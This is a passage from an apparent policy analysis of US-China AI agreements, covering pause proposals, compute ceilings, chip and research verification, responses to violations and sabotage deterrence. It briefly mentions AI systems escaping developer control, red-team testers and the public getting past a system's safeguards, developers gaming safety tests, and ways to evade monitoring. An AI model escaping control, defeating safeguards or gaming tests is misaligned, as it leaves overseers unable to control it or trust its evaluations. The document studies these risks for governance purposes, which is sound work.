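The states could also postpone the hardest choices until they know more about the technology. In Forethought's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), William MacAskill suggests that the United States promise to pause frontier development for one month when AI is about to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of experts, guided by technical and economic indicators, would decide when that point had come. Other countries could send delegates to the proposed convention if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights.

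During the month, the delegates would draft treaties on further AI development and on other problems that might soon become urgent, such as new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy when governments no longer need human soldiers. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say, because he thinks it would reject a more equal arrangement. He describes the proposal as unfinished.

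A month's pause is a small concession for a leader that is a year ahead, but it is a larger one now, because an American lead of 93 days would shrink by about a third if China ignored the pause. MacAskill thinks the United States might still agree, because the convention would make theft or an attack less likely and because American leaders may fear what rapid change would do to them. The follower could make its case while it still has some bargaining power, but it would have no assurance that the leader would keep the treaties afterwards. MacAskill recognises this weakness and suggests that the treaties include enforcement measures, such as moving further development into an international project.

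The trigger may be the hardest part to get right. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, so a panel that met today might well disagree about whether the trigger had been met. A commenter on the proposal adds that a government might make large promises because it expects never to have to keep them. It could then try to persuade the panel to wait.

### Narrower agreements

The two countries could let the race continue and agree on limits that require less sacrifice. Scher and colleagues discuss several precedents from arms control. States have banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people, without trying to prevent anyone from testing or accidentally making one. In 1963 the nuclear powers left underground tests out of their test ban because they were difficult to detect, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union limited those tests to 150 kilotons.

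A ban on a particular use of AI could follow the same pattern. For instance, the two states might promise never to let an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. Each would be safer if the other kept this promise, regardless of which had the better AI. But the same model can often do both permitted and forbidden work, so a state may have to trust what its rival says about its military systems.

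Requiring both states to pass the same tests before deployment would do more to make the race safer. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 so that a careless follower cannot overtake it. If the tests require a safety level of at least 0.5, the follower cannot go below that, so the leader can raise its own level to 0.8 and still win. This reduces the chance of disaster from 70% to 20%.

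This result depends on the tests measuring safety accurately and on both states using them. The tests would also have to cover systems that a company uses only internally, since those could escape or speed up research before any public release. To avoid revealing how close the race is, governments could report just whether a system had passed.

Finke considers limits on capabilities, such as a ban on AI that can copy itself without help or carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. Such a ban would target the danger directly and might never need loosening. However, nobody has yet found a way to define these levels so that developers could not get around them.

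Incident notices would require the least of both sides. Each government would promise to warn the other when, for example, an AI system had escaped its developer's control or attacked a foreign network by mistake. The warning could keep the other government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack, and would give it time to protect its systems. But a state would be most reluctant to report an accident in a secret project, which might be the most dangerous kind. Notices are a useful first step because neither side has to slow down, but for the same reason they do little to change the incentive to race.

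### What the leader and the follower would give up

| Design | Main limits | What continues | What the leader gives up | What the follower gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Use of existing models, and smaller training runs | The chance to extend its lead | The chance to catch up |
| Plan A | Hidden compute, secret research and progress above the shared ceiling | Joint progress, with a halt at top-expert level | Its lead and most of its technical secrets | Secrecy about its data centres, and the publication of advanced model weights |
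| Forethought's convention | Frontier development for one month | Everything the new treaties allow | A month of progress | A month of progress, and an equal say |
| Narrow agreements | Particular uses, or the release of untested systems | Most of the race | Some speed and secrecy | Some speed and secrecy, which it may need more |

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States would keep its better models and China would remain a few months behind. China might resent this, but a fixed gap is much less dangerous to it than a growing one. Plan A is more attractive to China because it would let China catch up. The United States would accept Plan A only if it considered the race very dangerous or expected to lose its lead anyway.

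The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would want Plan A either. China leads in areas such as batteries, robots and electricity generation, and may not believe that a lag of a few months in AI would let the United States dominate it. The plan's author accepts that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but says the United States would have more reason to want an agreement if China was catching up. If both states expect to do well in the race, neither may want a broad agreement, so narrower terms seem the more realistic place to start.

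### Conditions for loosening the limits

Finke assumes an agreement with a ceiling on training compute and asks what should allow the parties to raise it. He judges each possible condition by four criteria, which he ranks in this order:

1. Accuracy: the parties meet the condition only when they have dealt with the danger.
2. Sovereignty: a state can still act on its own judgment and has a plausible way out.
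3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition.
4. Precedent: states have used something similar successfully before.

Accuracy comes first because Finke assumes that the parties fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and expect large economic benefits from developing it safely. Less fearful governments would care more about the other three.

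| Condition for loosening or leaving | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition in the agreement | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Extraordinary events that let one state withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
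| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the only condition rated high for accuracy, but it is difficult to define. The parties could ask a council of experts whether AI had become safe enough, or require a system that withstands every attempt to misuse it. Finke describes paid testers who spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to misuse a system. They often got harmful output, but none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the condition had been that no tester could succeed on all ten, the parties would have raised the ceiling too early.

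States and companies would also try to influence the result. A developer that wanted the ceiling raised could design its systems to pass the tests without making them much safer. A state that wanted to keep the limits could secretly cause AI incidents. An absence of incidents under strict limits would also be weak evidence of what would happen without them. If ending the limits required a joint global project that included a particular state, that state could keep them in place by refusing to take part.

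Scher and colleagues suggest combining several conditions for ending the agreement. Safety researchers would need a record of success over many years and broad agreement that their methods work. States would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Requiring all of these would be safer than requiring any one, but a state that thought the parties would never meet them all would see the agreement as permanent.

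None of the arms control and environmental agreements that Finke reviewed specifies what the parties must achieve before it ends. Most rely on time limits and rights of withdrawal. Finke would keep the ceiling in place for five years while a new organisation proposes conditions for loosening it. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions by then, they either extend the agreement for two years or end it. This gives them time to learn what safe development requires, but a known date also lets them prepare for the agreement to end.

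### How a fixed end date can make a state leave early

Suppose two states are in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Each year, a state gets 4 if both hold back, 5 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. They agree to hold back for exactly five years, and both find out at the end of each year whether the other has complied.

In the fifth year, a state gets 4 by complying and 5 by racing. Its rival cannot respond by ending the agreement, which is ending anyway, so both states race that year whatever happened before. Neither then has anything to lose by racing in the fourth year, and the same reasoning applies to the third, the second and the first. The agreement therefore breaks down immediately, and each state gets 10 over the five years instead of 20.

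Now suppose there is no fixed end date, and each year the states expect the agreement to continue for another year with probability q. Complying is worth 2 more than a mutual race in every year that the agreement lasts, or 2/(1 − q) in total. Racing alone is worth 3 more, but only once. Complying is therefore at least as good if

2/(1 − q) ≥ 3,

which means that q must be at least one third. The yearly payoffs are the same as before, but the states now have a future agreement to lose.

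Real governments would not reason back through five years so precisely, but the last step is realistic. Finke expects developers who are confident that an agreement will lapse to prepare beforehand for a rapid expansion. A rival that saw these preparations might leave first. Under Finke's own proposal, a state might be able to end the agreement after five years just by rejecting every condition on offer, so its rival could have reason to start preparing in the fourth year.

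The limits should probably continue unless the parties agree to change them, with a separate right to withdraw. The parties could also raise the ceiling in small steps, as both Finke and Plan A envisage. A state that cheated just before a small increase would gain only a short head start and would put all the later increases at risk. The restart in Plan A is a bigger problem, because states might know the date in advance and stand to gain enormously from being ahead when it comes. The option to extend the halt helps only if the states have agreed who decides whether to use it.

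Finke recommends letting parties withdraw from the agreement with four months' notice. His main worry is that a state outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, he would not include a right to withdraw.

Scher and colleagues want to make the agreement difficult to leave. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. These terms would protect the other states much better if the departing state complied, but a great power that had decided to race would be very unlikely to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after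 it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. For the United States and China, a short notice period that a departing state would observe may give more warning than a long one it would ignore.

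## Checking that states comply

An agreement on AI needs verification, a way for each state to find out whether the others are complying. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes claims to check, from the size of a training run and the results of safety tests to the uses of a finished model. Most proposals begin with chips, which inspectors can count and monitor in use.

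Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit large training runs, and each sends inspectors to the other. China declares its chips and data centres. The American inspectors count the chips, confirm what they are running and look for undeclared ones. If the inspectors find a discrepancy, the two sides have to work out what caused it.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) group this work into three problems: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. For each, they look for the enforcement breaking point, the level of compute below which the methods stop working.

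### Declaring and counting the chips

China's declaration would list each chip, its serial number and its location. American officials would first compare the total with their own estimate, probably in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates, about 2.7 million based on the supply of chips and about 2.8 million based on the computing needs of China's AI industry. The second estimate involves more guesswork, which makes the close match less reassuring. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. American officials would therefore struggle to detect a declaration that left out half a million H100-equivalents.

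If China declared smuggled chips, it would be admitting that its companies had evaded US export controls, so the United States would probably have to promise in advance not to punish anyone for an honest declaration.

At each site, inspectors need to check only a random sample. If a share f of the declared chips is missing, a sample of n chips will reveal at least one gap with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/f, however large the site is. To detect that 1% of the chips are missing, inspectors would check about 300.

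New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies make them. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip as it leaves. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, since the parties could halt production at any factory they could not track. They assess only technical feasibility, however, and China might well refuse to halt a factory it built to escape American export controls.

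According to Astral Codex Ten, most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and governments could trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project therefore expects only about 1.5% of chips to stay hidden under Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary, similarly estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

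A small hidden share of the world's AI compute could still be a large part of one country's compute. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate, with 80% confidence, that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the start of the deal. If China owned a tenth of the world's compute, the upper figure would be 14% of its own. The project's median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before subtracting anything inspectors later find. Team members had different intuitions about these numbers and say they remain substantially uncertain.

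### Confirming what the chips are running

The inspectors could ask to see everything that the chips do, or have the operator switch off any chips whose use they cannot confirm. Both methods work today, but the first exposes companies' secrets and the second wastes the chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that would avoid both problems:

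1. Simple devices on the network cables record what goes into and comes out of the machines.
2. The devices turn each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record but does not reveal its contents. The inspectors receive the hash, and the operator keeps the record.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching records into sealed computers on the site.
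4. These computers confirm that each record fits its hash and repeat the original calculation.
5. The inspectors receive an answer in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the machine was running an approved model.

The operator cannot substitute an innocent record later, because its hash would differ. The inspectors learn whether the work was permitted, but they do not see the model's weights, the company's code or the customers' questions. Each side relies on processors it made itself for the checks that matter to it, and guards and cameras protect the equipment from tampering.

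Random checks suit this task because a state that cheats has to escape every one of them. If one job in a thousand breaks the rules, checking 3,000 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, assuming a check always recognises a forbidden job. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch would be an approved model doing forbidden work, since inspectors would have to judge the content of the work as well as the model.

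Cankaya wants the equipment to fit existing machines, to take weeks or months to install, and to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. Rodriguez and Cox report comparable costs for Plan A, with a few billion dollars at first and then 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Low costs would help a great deal, since cheaper monitoring prolonged the pause in Gan's model more than any other change. But nobody has yet tested Cankaya's design in a laboratory, let alone against a determined government.

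### Looking for undeclared capacity

Of the three tasks, the search for hidden chips is the first to fail as facilities get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. One image classifier they cite recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary commercial buildings. They are also more numerous, with an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, compared with an estimated 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts.

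These figures are for data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide. However, the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better.

Inspectors can also follow the paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, though it has identified the buildings that house only 15%. They think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Paperwork also needs checking, because what companies announce may not match what is on the ground. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of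 American Scientists study, compares announcements about two data centres, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with satellite images of the sites and finds that they do not always match.

A state might spread its hidden chips across many small sites, but it would then have to train one model across all of them. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay from July 2026, the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Developers keep improving decentralised training, so an agreement should not depend on it staying this limited.

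People may reveal secret projects that satellites miss. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence to be the most effective ways of finding such projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family.

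### Resolving an anomaly

Suppose that at one Chinese data centre, the sealed computers repeat a calculation and get a different answer. Cheating could explain this, but so could a faulty chip, a cosmic ray or an error in the checking software. If inspectors make 3,000 checks a day at each of 200 sites, and one check in 100,000 fails even when the state is complying, they will have about six false alarms a day. The agreement will soon collapse if they treat every failed check as a violation, but if they dismiss them all as malfunctions, a state that cheats can use the same excuse.

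Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, that ends in a finding of either error or cheating. The inspectors might begin by repeating the calculation on a different machine. If the calculation fails again, the operator could feed related records into the sealed computers, and then let engineers from both countries examine the hardware. The machines concerned could stay off in the meantime. Each step needs a deadline so that the dispute ends while there is still time to respond.

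An unexplained building is harder to check because inspectors have to get inside. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher points out that no member has ever used this power, so it is a weak precedent for searching a great power's military base. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve such searches. A visit would at least be a better basis for a decision than ambiguous intelligence, which helped convince the US government in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

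### What inspectors can do today

| Step | Possible now | Still to build or agree |
|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Lists that inspectors compare with sales records | Chips that reliably report their own location |
| Count them | Visits, serial numbers and factory inspections | Access to every factory |
| Confirm what they run | Full access for inspectors, or switching chips off | Monitoring that protects secrets and resists a hostile state |
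| Look for undeclared capacity | Satellites, sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers | Dependable ways to find smaller or deliberately hidden sites |
| Resolve an anomaly | Repeated tests, interviews and visits | A procedure that both sides accept before they need it |

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from July 2025, is the broadest study of these methods. It concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install special monitoring hardware in the data centres and build another data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse secret data without revealing it. The report also concludes that some activities will remain very hard to verify, especially the detailed behaviour of AI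 in weapons and other mobile devices, and that research and policy changes made now could reduce the cost and security risks of verification later.

The analysis makes four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to regulate even that work in detail.

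Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Over the same period, their rating of verifiability goes from "no" to "maybe" for a system that detects and responds to AI emergencies, and only from "very limited" to "limited" for rules on AI weapons. They think states could already verify that they were pooling resources for a joint project.

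Harack and colleagues' five-year timeline, counted from their report's publication, would end in the middle of 2030, and only if work had begun at once. The AI Futures Project expects workable monitoring for data centres to take one or two years. The difference may come largely from their goals, since Harack and colleagues want methods that would work even for secret military computing. States that need an agreement sooner could start with resident inspectors at commercial sites, switch off chips they cannot check, and adopt more discreet methods as engineers finish them.

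### How better algorithms weaken compute limits

Even perfect monitoring of large sites will not help if developers can train dangerous models on small ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that a later clarification confirmed the figure covers all stages of training. A reply to that post points out that the strongest models, such as Fable and Mythos, may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

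An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them at full speed need about four months to perform 10²⁶. Real training is less efficient and might take most of a year. A data centre with that many chips is at the edge of what satellites reliably detect, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations could take place there. Producing a new Claude would also require Anthropic's methods and a great deal more compute for experiments. Even so, the safety margin is much smaller than earlier estimates of frontier training runs would suggest.

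The margin also shrinks over time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs C operations today and the yearly improvement is r, the model will fit under a limit of L operations after

ln(C/L) / ln r years.

The table applies this to a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today. The limits come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of four proposed agreements.

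| Proposed limit (operations) | Time until the model fits, if r = 3 | If r = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷, the ban in two proposals | Already fits | Already fits |
| 10²⁵, the ban in another proposal | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 10²⁴, the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| 10²², below which that draft requires no approval | 8.4 years | 27 months |

Two of the four proposals would have allowed Anthropic to train most of its 2026 models, though both would have required a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations. If the states lowered the limit each year, inspectors would eventually have to search for facilities too small to detect. A cheat who trained a model equal to today's best in 2029 would have one of the best models in the world if development had halted, but an outdated one if the race had continued unrestrained.

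Kaplan's figure is a particular problem for Plan A, which depends on only monitored data centres having enough compute to exploit published algorithms. The post by backslashN suggests that unmonitored compute may already be close to enough. The project's median estimate of hidden Chinese compute is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in under a day at full speed. The monitored projects would still have far more compute and might stay well ahead, but the time a secret project would need to gain a decisive advantage, claimed to be over a decade, should be recalculated.

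The states could instead limit a result of training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies stop at agreed levels of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would continue only once they could better understand and monitor their models. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit, since a company that reached the agreed loss with less compute would still have to stop. Kaplan welcomes shared measures of this kind but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a state could respect the limit and still make its models more capable. Inspectors would also have to test the models, and to do that they would need to know that the models existed.

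### Why research is harder to check than hardware

Compliance with a research ban like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft also needs to be checked. Scher lists 28 ways to do this, from whistleblowers and interviews to automatic reviews of companies' code.

A researcher testing an idea may need very little hardware. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half were developed with less compute than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only at scale. A commenter on *AI 2040* estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, a secret group could find plenty of ideas but would struggle to learn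 which ones are valuable at scale.

Scher recommends that inspectors review the code for training runs at monitored data centres and look for unfamiliar methods. A state might make a discovery in secret, but inspectors would see something new if it used the discovery in its largest data centres. An AI system could do the review and report only suspected violations, so that people from a rival country would not have to read a company's code. The two sides would first have to establish that nobody could fool or sabotage the system.

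Researchers are fairly easy to track for now. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of them matter for frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them or work alongside them, as resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have done at nuclear plants since 1978. If research became illegal, many people would stop without any inspection, and Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level.

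These methods will lose much of their value once AI systems can do the research. A secret project would no longer have to recruit scientists who might reveal it, and AI systems running on hidden chips could design the experiments and run them. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for research restrictions too.

Whistleblower channels, interviews and signed statements from employees could begin almost immediately. Methods that detect forbidden research from chip activity need much more development. A government could use any of these methods to monitor researchers and suppress dissent or legitimate science.

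Companies have started to publish some of the information that inspectors would want. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. That would be useful practice for resident inspection, although admitting evaluators the company has chosen is much easier than admitting inspectors from a rival state.

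### How long governments can still restrain development

Barnett describes fifteen developments that could make restraint harder and asks whether governments could undo them. States that refuse inspections can change their minds, and engineers can repair a weak monitoring system. Collecting chips that had spread to many small owners would be difficult. Five developments are almost impossible to reverse: algorithmic progress, new and much more efficient approaches to AI, and the creation, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model.

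A promise not to train a dangerous model is much easier to check than a promise to destroy one, because nobody can prove that they have deleted a model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and developers routinely make many copies during training. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch how people use even small clusters.

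Barnett's category includes models that could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor. AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, so inspectors may not be able to concentrate on training for much longer. Barnett gives no date for this, because nobody can tell in advance how many untracked chips are too many or what a trained model will be able to do. Governments can keep the option of slowing down open without agreeing to it yet. They could start recording where chips are, require new chips to report their location, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places and pay for research on monitoring. China would have good reason to be suspicious of keeping chipmaking concentrated, since that would preserve its rivals' control over the supply.

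### When inspections expose a state to attack

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections often fail because a rival that sees enough to be confident a state is complying may also learn where the state is weak and how to attack it. Better cameras do not remove this problem. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness would reassure the rival while keeping the state safe.

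Suppose a rival would be satisfied after inspecting 60% of a state's sensitive sites, but could plan a successful attack after inspecting 40%. Then no level of inspection works, even if both states would comply. A method that reassured the rival after inspecting 30% of the sites would make an agreement possible, and so would any measure that made the sites less vulnerable. In one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the government had reason to fear that inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would also help the United States attack it.

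Confidential methods such as Cankaya's address part of this problem. If they work, a state can show that a data centre is obeying the rules without revealing its models or military plans. The state still has to let a rival's equipment into its data centres and trust that the equipment cannot leak anything important, so Cankaya gives both sides ways to check the devices.

Hashes cannot hide a data centre's location, size or source of electricity. This hardly matters for the biggest commercial sites, because satellite images already show them. Moving scattered chips into a few monitored sites is more dangerous, because an attacker would have fewer sites to hit. Inspectors would also learn the buildings' layout, which could help a saboteur.

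Checking compliance without exposing secrets is hardest at military bases. A state that claims to have no large AI cluster on a base cannot prove it with computer records, because there would be no cluster to produce them. Either inspectors have to look inside, or the rival has to infer the answer from satellite pictures, power lines and chip sales records. These indirect methods expose much less but leave more doubt. Keeping AI chips away from sensitive bases wherever possible would reduce the number of sites with this problem.

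The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite their deep distrust. Each could let the other learn where its missile silos were because it also had submarines that would survive an attack. The United States and China have some of the same protection today, since neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. They can therefore accept inspections more easily than Iraq could. Nuclear weapons offer less protection against sabotage or a cyberattack of uncertain origin. A state that expected either would have good reason to keep inspectors away from the power supply and cooling systems of its most important sites.

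## Responding to violations

Once inspectors conclude that a state has probably broken the agreement, the other state has to stop the forbidden work before it gives that state a decisive advantage. It needs a response that it would be willing to carry out and that both states could recover from if the inspectors were wrong. Threatening to resume development may deter a breakout, but it would not stop one that had already begun. Governments have other options, ranging from a phone call to an air strike.

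### Matching the response to the evidence

A response is worth making if

p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the violation is real, H is the harm that the response would prevent, and C is what it costs the state that makes it. Suppose a secret project would do its rival 50 units of harm. A response that would stop the project at a cost of 0.5 is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the project exists. One that costs 8 needs a chance above 16%, and one that costs 40 needs a chance above 80%. An agreement should therefore include cheap responses, so that a state with weak evidence can do something short of an attack.

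| Response | Who decides | How fast it acts | Cost to the state that responds | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Either government | Hours or days | Almost nothing | Some embarrassment |
| Extra inspection | A technical body or judge that both accept | Days or weeks | Staff time, and having to accept the same | The host loses some secrets and working time |
| Cutting off chips or cloud access | Governments of the supplying countries | A day for cloud access, months for chips | Lost sales | Supplies resume, but projects are late |
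| Sanctions | Each government, often with allies | Months or years | Lost trade and counter-sanctions | Companies may never recover their losses |
| Disabling compute | The state that holds the switch | Minutes or hours, if the switch works | Probably its own compute, in retaliation | An economic crisis |
| Force | A head of government | Hours or days after the order | Possibly a nuclear war | Deaths, and perhaps a war, over nothing |

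Scher and colleagues include most of these steps in their draft, along with visa bans. The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of its Executive Council. This arrangement would work well against a third country, but in a dispute between the two, the accused would have a seat on the council. A great power is unlikely to let an outside judge order its punishment, so the agreement should probably list penalties that each state may impose alone.

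One way to respond to a violation is to cut off the violator's supply of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten notes that only a few companies can design these chips, so governments could stop deliveries fairly easily. But the United States already restricts its chip sales to China, so it has less left to withhold. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* recommends, among other modest steps, relaxing export controls on certain conditions. If compliance with the agreement were one of those conditions, China would have something to lose by cheating.

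Acting on a false accusation also costs much more when the response is more severe. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. By that rough measure, mistakenly switching the data centre off for two weeks would cost about $20 million, which the accuser could repay. Switching off 10 gigawatts for a year would cost over $50 billion, not counting the harm to businesses that depend on the AI.

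### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might also attack each other's AI projects even if no agreement exists. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's bid to dominate them through superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state expects sabotage, none has much reason to attempt such a bid.

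MAIM works differently from its nuclear model, in which a state can retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where π is the chance of destroying all the rival's weapons, I is the cost of the strike and D is the damage from retaliation. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize has to be worth more than 910 when π is 10%, but only about 12 when π is 90%. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore keep the peace. The paper argues that a race to AGI offers no such protection, because the winner would be too dominant for anyone to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state therefore has to sabotage its rival's project before it succeeds.

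This arrangement is stable only if each state can see what its rival is building, can damage it without starting a war, and would rather slow down than fight when its own project is attacked. Supporters of MAIM therefore want governments to announce how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see into them. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

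A person can predict MAIM without recommending it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence (about 70% likely).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
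- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that the prediction is right. The result is sensitive to the inputs, which are one researcher's judgments. It would be 39% if each input were ten points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower.

Whether to recommend MAIM depends on how its possible results, a negotiated slowdown or a nuclear war, compare with an American race that nobody sabotages. If the slowdown is worth 1, the war 0 and the race 0.5, MAIM is the better choice only if it is more likely than not to end in the slowdown. Somebody who thinks a race would almost certainly end in disaster would accept much worse odds. The choice also affects practical advice since, as Delaney points out, a supporter of MAIM would leave data centres exposed to sabotage, while a supporter of an American race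 would harden them and promise severe retaliation.

### Whether sabotage would work

China would first have to notice that the United States was close to superintelligence. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely, but there may be no clear moment to act, because the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, also thinks that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges. METR's study of Anthropic supports this doubt, since even invited evaluators needed eleven weeks. A spy might see more, but would still have to judge what it meant.

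Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia is careful even though it does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft. Delaney adds that China could begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show the United States where China's limits were while there was still time to negotiate.

Destroying data centres would not delay a determined state for long. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, which models attacks on compute, finds that even the loss of 90% of a country's chips makes little difference if its suppliers keep working. Suppose a country's stock of compute would triple in a year, as the world's did in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. If the country lost 90% of its chips but deliveries continued as planned, it would regain its original level in seven months. After a year it would have 2.1 times its original compute instead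 of three times, which would put it only about four months behind schedule.

In the model, attacks on chip factories cause much longer delays, but only if they come early, before there is much evidence of danger. By the time a government is frightened enough to attack, its rival may already have most of the chips it needs. The rival can also take over the surviving chips in its country and give them to its leading company, which nearly cancels the effect of a large combined attack on data centres and factories. In every version of the model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by no more than three years. These results depend on uncertain forecasts of compute and algorithms, and the model covers only the destruction of compute. Corrupting a training run, or making a state distrust its own AI models, might work better.

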